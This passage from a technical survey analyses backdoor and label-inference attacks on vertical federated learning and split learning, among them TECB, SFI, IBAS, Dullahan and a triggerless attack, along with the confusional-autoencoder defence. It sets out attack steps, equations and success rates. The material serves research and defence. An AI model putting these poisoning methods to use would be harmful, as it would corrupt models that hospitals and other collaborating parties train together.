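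Chen, Yang and colleagues report in their abstract an ASR above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 with only 0.1% of target labels known. This is most impressive on CIFAR-100, where a trigger with no effect would have an ASR of about 1% even if test inputs from the target class were counted.

The 0.1% is harder to interpret, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and 0.1% of one class would be half an image. If the figure instead refers to all 50,000 training images, the attacker knows 50 target-class images, a tenth of that class. Fifty labels would still be few to obtain, but far more than the single sample that gradient replacement requires.

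The headline ASR also includes the effects of the optimised trigger and the first phase, so it does not measure how much gradient alignment adds. Separating these effects requires testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model and after each phase.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues class TECB as clean-label, even though, like label replacement, it reuses gradients from target-class samples.

### The confusional autoencoder

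Liu, Zou and colleagues propose a defence that changes the labels from which the active party computes gradients. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of small networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each true label $y$ into a fake label $\tilde y$, a set of probabilities spread over several classes, and the decoder reconstructs the true label from the fake one. The active party trains the shared model to predict the fake labels and uses the decoder to turn the model's predictions back into real ones.

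The active party trains the autoencoder beforehand on randomly generated labels, so it needs no data from the other parties. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}(y,\hat y)-\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\tilde y)-\lambda_2\,\text{Entropy}(\tilde y),$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\hat y$ is the decoder's reconstruction. Minimising the first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and minimising the second makes the fake label differ from the true one. The third term rewards fake labels that are spread across classes, which the paper calls confusion.

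For example, the encoder might turn "dog" into 45% dog and 55% cat, and "cat" into 55% dog and 45% cat. The decoder can still tell them apart. But if the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, the gradient for a dog is (0.05, −0.05), and an attacker reading the signs would conclude that the sample is a cat.

Without confusion ($\lambda_2 = 0$), the autoencoder mostly swapped one class for another, and the label replacement attack still succeeded. The attacker does not need to know what the target class is called, as long as all samples of that class receive the same fake label. Backdoor accuracy fell as confusion increased.

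Why it fell is less clear, because an encoder with confusion also gives all samples of a class the same fake label. It may have fallen because the fake labels of different classes become more alike, so a small error in the triggered sample's embedding can make the decoder output another class.

Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the autoencoder weakened the backdoor about as much as adding noise to gradients did, but harmed the main task much less. Gradient sparsification, in which the active party sends only the largest gradient entries, left backdoor accuracy high and reduced main-task accuracy. This conflicts with the earlier results of Liu, Yi and Chen, who found that sparsification could weaken gradient replacement on NUS-WIDE without hurting the main task.

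The defence's designers acknowledge that an attacker with labelled auxiliary data can still learn how its own embeddings relate to the real labels, whatever labels the active party uses for training. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder cut label inference accuracy from 100% to almost zero when the attacker used individual gradients, but only from 69.8% to between 64.2% and 66.1% when the attacker fine-tuned its bottom model on 40 labelled samples.

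*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tests the autoencoder against attackers of this kind, with two passive parties and four attacks that do not rely on gradient replacement: VILLAIN, BASL, Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, and a trigger that overwrites part of the embedding. Each cell shows the result without the defence and then with it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy | CINIC-10, ASR | CINIC-10, main-task accuracy |
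|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 91.0% → 81.1% | 72.3% → 63.9% | 93.6% → 1.3% | 58.1% → 41.2% |
| BASL | 94.0% → 6.2% | 72.6% → 41.6% | 93.7% → 31.5% | 57.8% → 38.0% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 73.1% → 59.0% | 71.9% → 70.5% | 93.6% → 0.4% | 58.1% → 34.0% |
| Overwriting trigger | 88.7% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 61.3% | 92.9% → 0.3% | 57.2% → 41.7% |

In this table, the defence either left most of the attack's success intact or reduced main-task accuracy by at least 15 points. The loss of accuracy is surprising, since Liu, Zou and colleagues had reported a drop of only about one point on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be that Hu and colleagues used a four-layer top model, which might learn the fake labels less reliably than the simpler set-up the autoencoder was designed for.

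## Surrogate models for the half of the network the attacker cannot see

A surrogate model stands in for the part of the network that the attacker cannot see. A passive party in vertical learning can build a surrogate of the active party's top model and use it to optimise a trigger towards any class without waiting for gradients. A server in split learning runs the later layers but never handles the client's inputs, so it builds a surrogate of the client's layers to estimate the embedding that a triggered input would produce. In both cases, the attacker develops the trigger on the surrogate and needs it to work on the real network.

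### Model completion

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, introduced model completion, which turns a passive party's bottom model into a full classifier. Honest training does most of the work, because the active party's gradients teach the bottom model to extract features that predict the labels. The attacker then does the rest:

1. It follows the protocol until training ends and keeps its trained bottom model $f_a$.
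2. It adds a few randomly initialised layers, called the inference head $g$, so that $g(f_a(x_a))$ predicts a class from the attacker's features $x_a$.
3. It fine-tunes the combined network on a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones.

The last step uses semi-supervised learning, in which the attacker trains the network on the known labels and on its own predictions for the unlabelled samples. In one set-up, the attacker had 40 labelled samples, compared with 50,000 in the training set. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy that many labels from its own employees. On a medical image dataset, 70 labelled samples gave an F1 score of 0.7614 out of a maximum of 1.

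The completed model can label any sample for which the attacker has features, including new samples at inference. Fu and colleagues also describe an active version, in which the attacker rescales its bottom model's updates during training so that the top model relies more on that bottom model. VILLAIN later used a higher learning rate for the same purpose.

The inference head learns to make the best prediction it can from the attacker's embedding alone, whereas the top model learns how much weight to give that embedding relative to the other parties' embeddings. This difference matters little when the attacker only wants to infer labels, as in Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, but it matters more when the attacker uses the surrogate to design a trigger.

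### Generating triggers through the completed model

Gu and Bai (2023) built the backdoor attack LR-BA on model completion. Liu and colleagues say it uses the reconstructed surrogate to generate triggers. *VTarbel* (2025) adds that it trains an auxiliary model on labelled data and aligns embeddings with representations of the target class. LR-BA also fine-tunes the bottom model to produce chosen embeddings, so the attacker probably first completes its model, then searches for an embedding that the surrogate assigns to the target class, and finally trains its bottom model to output that embedding for triggered inputs.

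In its simplest form, such a search looks for

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e}\ \ell\big(g(e),\,\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the target class. The attacker can compute this loss for any class and repeat the search as often as it likes, because it owns every part of the surrogate.

If the attacker fine-tunes its bottom model after joint training has ended, the top model never has to learn the trigger. The bottom model maps the trigger to $e^*$, and the top model only has to treat $e^*$ like other embeddings of the target class. This would avoid the mismatch that clean-label poisoning creates. But a passive party that controls its embeddings at inference could also send $e^*$ directly, much as Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack does, so the trigger would be most useful if someone else ran the bottom model.

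An embedding that fools the surrogate can still fail on the real top model. Suppose both are linear, and there is one other party with embedding $e_b$. Let $V_j$ be the surrogate's weights for class $j$, and let $W_j^a$ and $W_j^b$ be the top model's weights on the two parties' embeddings. Ignoring constant terms, the surrogate prefers the target class to the true class $y$ when

$$(V_\tau - V_y)\cdot e^* > 0,$$

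but the real model does so only when

$$(W_\tau^a - W_y^a)\cdot e^* > (W_y^b - W_\tau^b)\cdot e_b.$$

The right-hand side is the other party's evidence for the true class, which the surrogate leaves out. The weights on the left can also differ between the surrogate and the real top model. For example, one element of the attacker's embedding might indicate wheels. The surrogate has few other features to use, so it may learn a weight of 3 for that element in favour of "truck" over "frog". If the other party's half of the image usually shows the cab, the top model may learn a weight of only 0.5. Setting the element to 2 then adds 6 to the surrogate's score for "truck" but only 1 to the top model's. If the other party's evidence for "frog" is worth 4, the attack succeeds on the surrogate but fails on the top model.

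Amplifying the embedding can outweigh the other party's evidence, but only if the direction estimated from the surrogate is right. It may be wrong on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where model completion got most labels wrong in Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests.

An attacker that could see the real model's predictions could correct such errors. Zhao and colleagues list three versions of the HijackVFL attack. Two assume that the passive party sees the top model's output probabilities at inference, which Zhao and colleagues object contradicts the vertical setting. The third instead needs labelled samples covering all the classes. LR-BA is not among the nine attacks they compared, so it is unclear how well its triggers would work on their more realistic datasets.

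### Why a split-learning server needs a surrogate

In split learning, the server controls the layers $f_s$ and can train them to respond to any embedding. But the trigger, such as a sticker on an object in front of a camera, has to go on the input, which the client's layers $f_c$ turn into an embedding. For a triggered image $x^*$, the attack needs $f_s(f_c(x^*))$ to lead to the target class. The server cannot compute $f_c(x^*)$, so it trains a surrogate $f_c'$ and uses $f_c'(x^*)$ instead.

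A server that takes part in every prediction could change the results without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful when the client runs the finished network without the server, or when the attacker wants someone else to activate it with a physical object. Malicious clients do not need a surrogate for the early layers, because they run those layers themselves and can add triggers to their own data. SafeSplit is a defence against attacks by such clients.

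### Surrogates that learn the trigger

*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested two attacks on plain split learning, where the server has the labels. The attacker, who controlled the server, also knew the architecture of the client's layers and held as much data as each client, drawn from the same distribution. The trigger was an 8×8 square of random pixels, which covers about 8% of an MNIST image.

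In the surrogate client attack, the server secretly runs an extra client of its own. It puts the trigger on half of this client's data, relabels those samples as the target class, and trains on the combined loss

$$\ell_{\text{comb}} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

Tajalli and colleagues hoped that sending the gradient of this loss to both clients would also change the honest one. But the poisoned loss does not depend on the honest client's embedding $e$. If the server differentiates the combined loss in the usual way, the honest client therefore receives

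$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{comb}}}{\partial e} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{honest}}}{\partial e},$$

which is its ordinary gradient made smaller. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which largely compensates for the overall size of gradients, so even the shrinking probably had little effect.

Only the surrogate and the server's layers learn from the triggered images. The surrogate can learn to turn the trigger into a strong, distinctive signal, and the server's layers learn to respond to that signal, but nothing trains the honest client's layers to produce it.

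In the autoencoder attack, the server trains two complete networks on its own data, one with clean images and one with triggered images. It then trains an autoencoder to convert the first network's embeddings into the second's. During the real training, it passes half of the client's embeddings through the autoencoder and returns the resulting gradients directly to the client.

Tajalli and colleagues explain why these gradients cannot teach the client the trigger. For a single layer with weight $w$ and input $x$, gradient descent changes the weight by

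$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The server controls $g$ but not $x$. If the trigger is a white pixel (value 1) where the client's images are black (value 0), the weight on that pixel changes by $-\eta g \times 0 = 0$, whatever gradient the server sends. The server would have to rescale the gradient to make up for the missing trigger, and it cannot do so without knowing the inputs.

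An autoencoder fitted to the server's own networks may also produce embeddings unlike anything the real client would send, because two networks trained from different starting points can be equally accurate but use different elements of their embeddings for the same feature.

The surrogate client attack did well on MNIST, where ASR reached 100% with the network StripNet and a cut after the first layer. It mostly failed on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Its best results there were 78.6% and 78.7%, but most were far lower, and it succeeded mainly with a single honest client and a very early cut. The autoencoder attack's ASR was close to zero in most settings. These figures probably exclude images already in the target class, since a trigger with no effect would otherwise score about 10%.

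Tajalli and colleagues suspected that MNIST was too easy. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a few such layers can preserve the shape of a trigger even if they were not trained on it. A handwritten-letter dataset gave almost the same results as MNIST, while Fashion-MNIST cut down to five classes still resisted the attack, so the number of classes did not explain the difference. In their initial tests, a smaller 4×4 trigger reached an ASR of at most 30% on MNIST. Retraining only the final layer on clean MNIST images also weakened the backdoor, cutting ASR from 100% to 57.41%.

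### Pulling the client towards the surrogate

The server can train its surrogate on the trigger and then make the real client imitate the surrogate. In *Chronic Poisoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call their version SFI (steal, finetune and implant). For SFI, the server also needs the labels but does not have to know the client's architecture.

1. **Steal.** The clients train normally. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains a surrogate, called the shadow model, on a small dataset that includes triggered samples relabelled as the target class. An auxiliary classifier learns to tell triggered embeddings from clean ones, and training the shadow model to help this classifier pushes the two kinds apart.
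2. **Finetune.** The server trains the shadow model, the auxiliary classifier and its own layers together on the small dataset, without involving the clients. Its layers now respond to the trigger, at least when it passes through the shadow model.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes the shadow model and its own layers. It then sends the clients gradients that make their embeddings resemble the shadow model's.

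The gradients in the last stage come from two losses. A discriminator $D$ learns to estimate the probability that an embedding came from the shadow model, and the client minimises $\log\big(1-D(f_c(x))\big)$ to fool it. The client also minimises the ordinary loss $\ell(f_s(f_c(x)),y)$ on its true labels. An earlier method, the feature-space hijacking attack, dropped this ordinary loss, but Yu and colleagues keep it because they argue that dropping it here would sharply reduce main-task accuracy at first and make the attack easier to notice.

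SFI makes the clients' embeddings compatible with server layers that already contain the backdoor. If the clients' filters become similar enough to the shadow model's, they should respond to the trigger similarly. SFI does not get around Tajalli and colleagues' objection, since the clients still never see a triggered image.

The tests used ten clients and a ResNet18 network, cut either before or after its first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it). The main-task columns list accuracy without the attack first, then with it.

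| Dataset | Main task, earlier cut | ASR, earlier cut | Main task, later cut | ASR, later cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% → 95.8% | 88.5% | 99.1% → 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% → 89.9% | 95.5% | 92.6% → 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% → 91.6% | 86.8% | 93.9% → 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% → 52.8% | 89.5% | 56.1% → 51.4% | 91.2% |

The server needed only 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, of which 100 carried the trigger. Accuracy on the main task fell by 3.3 to 5.7 points, which Yu and colleagues describe as a limited effect. But on MNIST with the later cut, the error rate rose more than sixfold, from 0.9% to 5.7%, which a client familiar with the task might well notice. ASR also varied widely around the averages, ranging from 52% to 99% on CIFAR-10 depending on the source and target classes.

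### Copying a client that has never seen the trigger

The server can also train its surrogate on clean data only. The surrogate then shows how an ordinary client would respond to the trigger, and the server adapts its own layers to that response.

In *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) call such a surrogate a parrot model. After each pass through the client's data, the server freezes its own layers and trains the parrot on public images with correct labels. The parrot's loss is low only if the server's layers classify its embeddings correctly, so training pushes it towards encoding images as the client does. The server then puts the trigger on public images and runs them through the parrot. In each batch of 32, it replaces one of the client's embeddings with one from a triggered image and changes the label to the target class.

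Xi and colleagues tested four triggers on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate ranged from 77.85% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, to 98.62% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern. Poisoning the client's data directly, which a server cannot do, gave at least 98.74% for all four. Main-task accuracy was between 84.24% and 86.32%, compared with 87.20% without an attack.

Xi and colleagues say that the altered gradients build the backdoor into the client's layers. This is doubtful, because the client combines the gradient for the replaced embedding with its own clean image, as in the autoencoder attack. The backdoor is more likely to be mainly in the server's layers, which learn to recognise the embeddings that an ordinary client produces for triggered images. Xi and colleagues could have tested this by sending the client only unaltered gradients while training the server's layers on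 the triggered embeddings.

Dullahan, the attack by Pu and colleagues, comes close to meeting that test because the server never alters the gradients. It applies to three-part split learning, where the server does not receive labels. The server records the client's embeddings during training. It also holds auxiliary data about 10% the size of the training set, from which it can pick out samples of the target class. The attack then has four steps.

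**Building the surrogate.** The server trains a discriminator to tell the client's real embeddings from the surrogate's. It trains the surrogate $f_c'$ to fool the discriminator by minimising

$$\log\big(1 - D(f_c'(x_{\text{aux}}))\big),$$

where $D$ now estimates the probability that an embedding came from the real client. SFI uses a discriminator to change the client, whereas Dullahan changes only the surrogate. However, the discriminator checks only whether the surrogate's embeddings look realistic as a group. A surrogate could encode cats the way the client encodes dogs and still pass.

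**Finding the trigger embedding.** The server adds a 4×4 white square to each of its $n$ auxiliary images and measures how much each element of the surrogate's embedding changes on average:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f_c'(x_i)-f_c'(x_i^*)\big|.$$

The method selects the elements that change most, 50 by default, and records their average values over the triggered images. These positions and values form the trigger embedding. The method could fail for an element that rises in some images and falls in others, because the element would change by a large amount on average, but its average value might not resemble its value in any one triggered image.

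**Choosing a target anchor.** The server does not see labels or the client's final layers, so it needs another way to specify the target class. It runs the recorded embeddings through its own layers and sorts the outputs into $K$ clusters, where $K$ is the number of classes. It then runs its $m$ target-class auxiliary samples $x_j$ through the surrogate and its own layers, and finds the cluster centre $C_k$ with the smallest total distance

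$$d_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert C_k - f_s(f_c'(x_j))\big\rVert_2.$$

This centre is the target anchor $t$. The client's final layers should assign outputs near it to the target class.

**Editing the server's layers.** After normal training ends, the server writes the trigger values into copies of the recorded embeddings. It fine-tunes its layers to minimise both

$$\lVert f_s(\tilde e_i) - t\rVert_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert f_s(e_i) - o_i\rVert_2,$$

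where $e_i$ is a recorded embedding, $\tilde e_i$ is the copy with the trigger values, and $o_i$ is the original output for $e_i$. The first term sends triggered embeddings to the target anchor, and the second keeps clean predictions the same.

Each cell below gives the ASR for one network and dataset.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 75.4% |
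| ResNeXt50 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| VGG16 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 81.4% |

Main-task accuracy fell by at most 1.18 points. When the server did not know the client's architecture and used a surrogate of a different design, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still around 70% to 75% for the first two networks, and slightly higher than before for VGG16. Pu and colleagues also tested whether the client could defend itself by adding random noise to its training images. For ResNet50, the stronger noise reduced main-task accuracy before the attack from 81.30% to 74.30%, while ASR rose from 75.4% to 83.3%.

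### How surrogate error makes a trigger fail

The server trains its layers on the surrogate's triggered embeddings, but at inference they receive the real client's:

$$f_c(x^*) = f_c'(x^*) + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the surrogate's error on that image. Suppose the server's layers choose the target class when $v\cdot e > b$, for some vector $v$ and threshold $b$. With the real client, the left-hand side becomes

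$$v\cdot f_c'(x^*) + v\cdot\Delta.$$

The trigger fails if the error pushes this sum below $b$. For example, the surrogate might predict that a white square raises element 7 of the embedding to 2, and the server's layers might learn to choose the target class when element 7 exceeds 1. If the square instead changes element 12 of the real client's embedding and leaves element 7 at 0.1, the backdoor does not activate. The server cannot check this beforehand because it cannot run a triggered image through the real client.

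Xi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They varied the depth of the parrot while keeping the client's part at three convolutional layers. The table gives ASR on the real client. BadNet adds a small visible patch, and Blended faintly mixes in a second image.

| Layers in the parrot | BadNet | SIG | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.13% | 19.47% | 10.54% | 2.93% |
| 2 | 94.33% | 94.43% | 71.80% | 2.50% |
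| 3 | 96.92% | 98.62% | 71.75% | 84.34% |
| 4 | 98.69% | 99.70% | 80.83% | 85.83% |
| 5 | 89.99% | 98.42% | 91.84% | 84.03% |

With a one-layer surrogate, all four triggers failed, though main-task accuracy was about the same as in the other rows. With two layers, the patch and the wave pattern worked but the warp still did not. The response to a subtle warp probably depends on several layers together, so a shallow surrogate predicts it badly. Small differences in the table mean little, because the paper elsewhere reports different results, 84.34% for Blended and 77.85% for WaNet, with what appears to be the same three-layer parrot.

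A server that does not know the client's architecture can still choose a depth for its surrogate. Xi and colleagues train surrogates of increasing depth and stop when an extra layer no longer lowers the loss. In their results, a surrogate that is too deep weakens the attack much less than one that is too shallow.

A surrogate's main-task accuracy is a poor guide to whether the trigger will work. When Pu and colleagues joined their ResNet50 surrogate to the trained server and final layers, accuracy was only 55.48%, compared with 81.30% for the real network. Yet Dullahan's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 75.4%. The surrogate only has to predict how the trigger changes the embedding, which may be fairly easy in the first few layers when the trigger is a bright square.

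Errors in that prediction may explain why Dullahan is sometimes unstable. For ResNeXt50 on MNIST, ASR ranged from about 60.5% to 99.7% as the number of selected elements varied between 10 and 100. Pu and colleagues suggest that differences between the client and the surrogate were partly responsible. They also note that MNIST images already contain many white pixels, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a white square.

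Even an accurate surrogate can become outdated. In Xi and colleagues' published algorithm, the parrot stops training when the attack begins, but the client keeps changing. The same kind of mismatch occurs in vertical learning when the bottom model changes.

### Is split learning resistant to server-side backdoors?

Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to backdoors planted by the server. The three later attacks were much more successful. The table compares all five on CIFAR-10.

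| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | What the server alters | Labels from the client | Server's own data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | Clean and triggered images | The combined loss | Yes | As much as each client (6,250 to 25,000 images) | At most 78.7%, usually far lower |
| Autoencoder | Two networks, one trained on clean and one on triggered images | Half of the embeddings, and so the gradients | Yes | As much as each client | Mostly near zero |
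| SFI | Clean and triggered images, through the server's layers | The client's gradients and the server's layers | Yes | 2,500 images | 86.8% to 91.8% |
| IBAS | Clean images, through the server's layers | One embedding and label per batch | Yes | 10,000 images | 77.9% to 98.6% |
| Dullahan | The client's recorded embeddings and clean images | The server's layers, after training | No | 5,000 images | 75.4% to 81.4% |

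Neither access to labels nor a lack of data explains the disagreement. The server in Tajalli and colleagues' attacks had every label, whereas Dullahan worked without any from the client. Tajalli and colleagues' server also held more images than SFI's and often more than Dullahan's, and cutting the MNIST training set to 10,000 images did not lower their ASR.

Control over gradients helps in some attacks but is not necessary. SFI uses it to change the client, while Dullahan leaves every gradient untouched.

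In Tajalli and colleagues' tests with LeNet on MNIST, their surrogate client attack worked with the two earliest cuts and failed completely with the third. But newer attacks still worked when the client held more layers. SFI's ASR was higher with the later cut on all four datasets, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the client having more capacity to encode the trigger. Dullahan's ASR changed little when Pu and colleagues gave the client four, seven or ten layers of a ResNet.

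The results probably differ because the attacks handle the gap between the surrogate and the client differently. Tajalli and colleagues assumed that the client must end up encoding triggered images as a poisoned client would, and argued that this was very unlikely to happen by chance. That is a good reason to expect their own attacks to fail, but it does not apply to Dullahan, which fits the server's layers to the way an unpoisoned client already responds, and it probably does not apply to IBAS. SFI also needs this match, but it trains the client towards the surrogate instead of leaving the match to chance. Tajalli and colleagues left open whether a server could plant a backdoor in the upper part of a network without access to the training data.

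This explanation is still partly a guess, because the studies used different networks and triggers. Xi and colleagues ran four of the attacks side by side, but their versions of the earlier ones gave very different results from the originals. For SFI on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, they report main-task accuracy of 38.74%, compared with 88.2% to 91.6% in Yu and colleagues' paper. For the autoencoder attack, they report an ASR of 92.42% and main-task accuracy of 10.49%, whereas Tajalli and colleagues found an ASR near zero and almost no loss of accuracy. A model that assigned every image to the target class would have an ASR of 100% and accuracy of 10%, so the high ASR in the re-test probably reflects a broken model more than a working backdoor.

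The later results may also be too favourable to the attacker. All three studies describe the server's data as public or similar to the client's, but take it from the same dataset as the client's training images. A server that helps a hospital train a model might have public X-rays from other machines and patients, and a surrogate trained on those would probably copy the hospital's layers less accurately. None of the three studies tested this. Xi and colleagues did find that ASR fell when the parrot had fewer training images, although it remained high with 2,000 images.

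## Why backdoors fail to activate when many parties contribute features

Attacks on vertical learning often succeed with two parties and fail with four or more. An obvious cause is that the honest parties' features provide evidence for the true class, which weakens the trigger's effect.

### How honest parties dilute a trigger

Suppose four passive parties hold equal shares of a frog photograph, the top model is linear, and one party wants the answer "truck". Let $b_k$ be the number of points by which honest party $k$'s embedding puts "frog" ahead of "truck", and let $a$ be the number of points by which the attacker's embedding puts "truck" ahead of "frog". Between these two classes, the model chooses "truck" when

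$$a > b_1 + b_2 + b_3.$$

If the whole photograph would put "frog" ahead of "truck" by 8 points and four parties each hold a quarter, the three honest parties contribute a lead of 6, which the attacker must exceed. A quarter of a real truck photograph would give "truck" only about 2 points, so the attacker needs an embedding that contributes more than three times as much as a normal one. With two parties, each half is worth 4 points, and the attacker needs only slightly more than a normal truck embedding provides. With $K$ equal parties, the attacker's embedding must contribute more than $K-1$ times the normal amount.

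An attacker that adds a trigger to its real embedding has a harder task, because that embedding still contains 2 points of evidence for "frog". The trigger alone must be worth more than 8 points, which equals four normal contributions. VILLAIN's trigger does not automatically get stronger as more parties join.

Dilution also makes a clean-label trigger harder to learn, because the honest parties' features already identify the trucks that carry it. Even if the attacker hides its own features, the honest parties' features put "truck" ahead by 4 points with two parties and by 6 with four. If these were the only two classes, the model would give "truck" a probability of 98.2% with two parties and 99.75% with four. The remaining error, which sets the size of the training step, is about seven times smaller with four parties. A low ASR can therefore mean that the model barely learned the trigger,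 or that it learned the trigger but the honest parties' features outweighed it.

### Three backdoor attacks with more parties

In their February 2026 study, Liu and colleagues compared VILLAIN, BASL and Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL with a triggerless attack of their own. The active party held only labels, and the attacker knew one labelled sample per class. The image datasets were split among four passive parties, and Criteo, an ad-click prediction dataset, among three. An appendix repeats the comparison in what the study calls a two-party setting. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) in that setting and then with three or four passive parties, measured over all inputs the attacker manipulated.

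| Dataset | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | BASL | Triggerless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.66% → 1.89% | 94.93% → 2.05% | 70.15% → 1.97% | 100.00% → 93.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.00% → 11.57% | 100.00% → 7.00% | 62.19% → 7.11% | 100.00% → 86.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.35% → 7.85% | 100.00% → 9.19% | 15.84% → 9.14% | 100.00% → 85.08% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.42% → 0.00% | 98.11% → 1.20% | 9.54% → 4.88% | 100.00% → 88.54% |
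| Criteo | 99.97% → 99.96% | 100.00% → 99.92% | 100.00% → 99.90% | 100.00% → 100.00% |

On the image datasets, none of the three backdoor attacks exceeded a 12% success rate with four passive parties. But in the two-party setting, the attacker was probably the only party sending embeddings, because the active party contributed no features. The triggerless attack's 100% success rate there on MNIST and CINIC-10 supports this, since it matches the study's separate results for one passive party, not those for two (97.23% and 94.29%). If the attacker was alone, the table compares an attacker that supplies the whole input with one that supplies a quarter of it.

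In the two-party setting where BadVFL succeeded, it also reduced main-task accuracy to 50.02% on CIFAR-10 and 38.19% on CINIC-10, compared with 75.43% and 60.97% under the triggerless attack, which does not alter training. VILLAIN caused no comparable loss on these datasets.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the triggers in the four-party setting, because it correctly classified most triggered target-class training samples, with a rate above 79% in ten of the twelve combinations of attack and image dataset. However, this is weak evidence unless the rate is higher than for target-class samples in general. For BASL on CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 94.28% of the triggered samples and 78.01% of all target-class samples, so the trigger may have helped. For VILLAIN, the figures were 72.06% and 78.64%, so there is no sign that the model had learned to rely on the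 trigger.

The high ASR on Criteo, an apparent exception to dilution, may have little to do with triggers. Under VILLAIN, the model correctly classified 99.81% of target-class training samples, but its overall test accuracy was 77.54%. Most advertisements get no click. If the target was "no click" and three quarters of the samples belonged to that class, these figures would mean that the model assigned about nine in ten of the remaining samples to the target class even without a trigger. A trigger with no effect would then have an ASR of around 90%. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the attacks they tested on Satellite worked best when the target was the largest class.

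### The four explanations

Liu and colleagues give four reasons for the failures on image data:

1. Attackers inferred labels poorly, so they put many triggers on samples from other classes.
2. Attackers implanted triggers only in training data, and the test data have a somewhat different distribution.
3. To avoid detection, attackers changed embeddings only slightly.
4. Honest parties diluted the malicious embedding.

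The second and third reasons cannot explain the collapse by themselves. The two-party setting used the same training and test sets, and VILLAIN's ASR there was above 98% on every dataset. A small trigger becomes a problem mainly when it has to overcome more evidence from honest parties, so the third reason depends on the fourth.

Poor label inference may help explain why the backdoor fails with more parties, even though the measured inference rate does not fall. On CIFAR-10, the rate under VILLAIN was about 21% both in the two-party setting and with four passive parties, yet ASR fell from 99.35% to 7.85%. The similar rates may hide a difference in which samples the attacker poisoned. In the two-party setting, the model assigned 99.17% of the poisoned training samples to the target class. With four passive parties, it assigned only 20.49% of them to that class, although it recognised 72.06%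 of those that truly belonged there. Dividing 20.49% by 72.06% suggests that at most about 28% of the poisoned samples were from the target class. The trigger would then have appeared mostly with other labels, giving the top model little basis for linking it to the target.

The first and fourth explanations therefore both remain plausible after this experiment. A clearer test would give the attacker the true labels of the samples it poisons and change only the number of honest parties.

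### Whether the baselines had a fair test

The three older attacks were probably at a disadvantage. Their label inference rates were almost identical to one another and to the triggerless attack's, ranging from 54.49% to 55.17% on MNIST and from 20.46% to 21.38% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that all four used the same inference method. VILLAIN has its own method, which inferred labels correctly far more often in Bai and colleagues' tests. In those tests, VILLAIN's ASR was also close to 100% on both datasets with four parties, so adding parties does not always defeat it.

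The triggerless attack also scales up its embedding to offset the honest parties' contributions, whereas VILLAIN's standard trigger is not adjusted for them. A fairer comparison would strengthen every attack in proportion to the number of honest parties, or apply the same embedding size limit to all of the attacks.

The learning rate may matter too. The triggerless attack's main results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are identical to those in a later table where every party used a learning rate of 1, whereas Zhao and colleagues list 0.01 for the original VILLAIN. It is unclear how much this difference affected the baselines, but the triggerless attack was sensitive to the learning rate. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 50.55% when every party used 0.01 for ten passes through the data.

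BASL failed on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 even in the two-party setting, where dilution was probably impossible. The triggerless attack sends a similar vector and succeeded every time. The main difference is that BASL also poisons training. If it put its vector on samples whose class it had wrongly inferred, it would have taught the top model to associate that vector with other classes. An attacker with poor label information might therefore do better by not poisoning training.

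Other tests of BASL gave the attacker more labels and got better results. *VTarbel* (2025) gave the attacker 10% of the target class's training samples and measured an attack success rate of 84.05% on CIFAR-10, even with an anomaly detector. In Zhao and colleagues' re-test, BASL also worked well on CIFAR-10 and VILLAIN failed, whereas Liu and colleagues had ranked VILLAIN above BASL in their two-party test.

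The attack success rate (ASR) can be unstable even within one set-up. Zhao and colleagues found that the ASR of BAEVFL on the Vehicle dataset fell from 100% to 0% between consecutive passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later. A finished model's ASR can therefore depend on when training stopped.

### The triggerless attack

Liu and colleagues' attacker follows the protocol throughout training and only records its own embeddings. It then works as follows:

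1. It computes embeddings for its labelled samples and uses them to sort the recorded embeddings into clusters, one for each class.
2. It finds the centre of the target-class cluster, $\bar e_\tau$.
3. It builds malicious embeddings

$$\tilde e = \eta\,\bar e_\tau + \delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the amplification factor and $\delta$ is random noise that makes each embedding slightly different.

4. At inference, it sends one of these in place of its real embedding.

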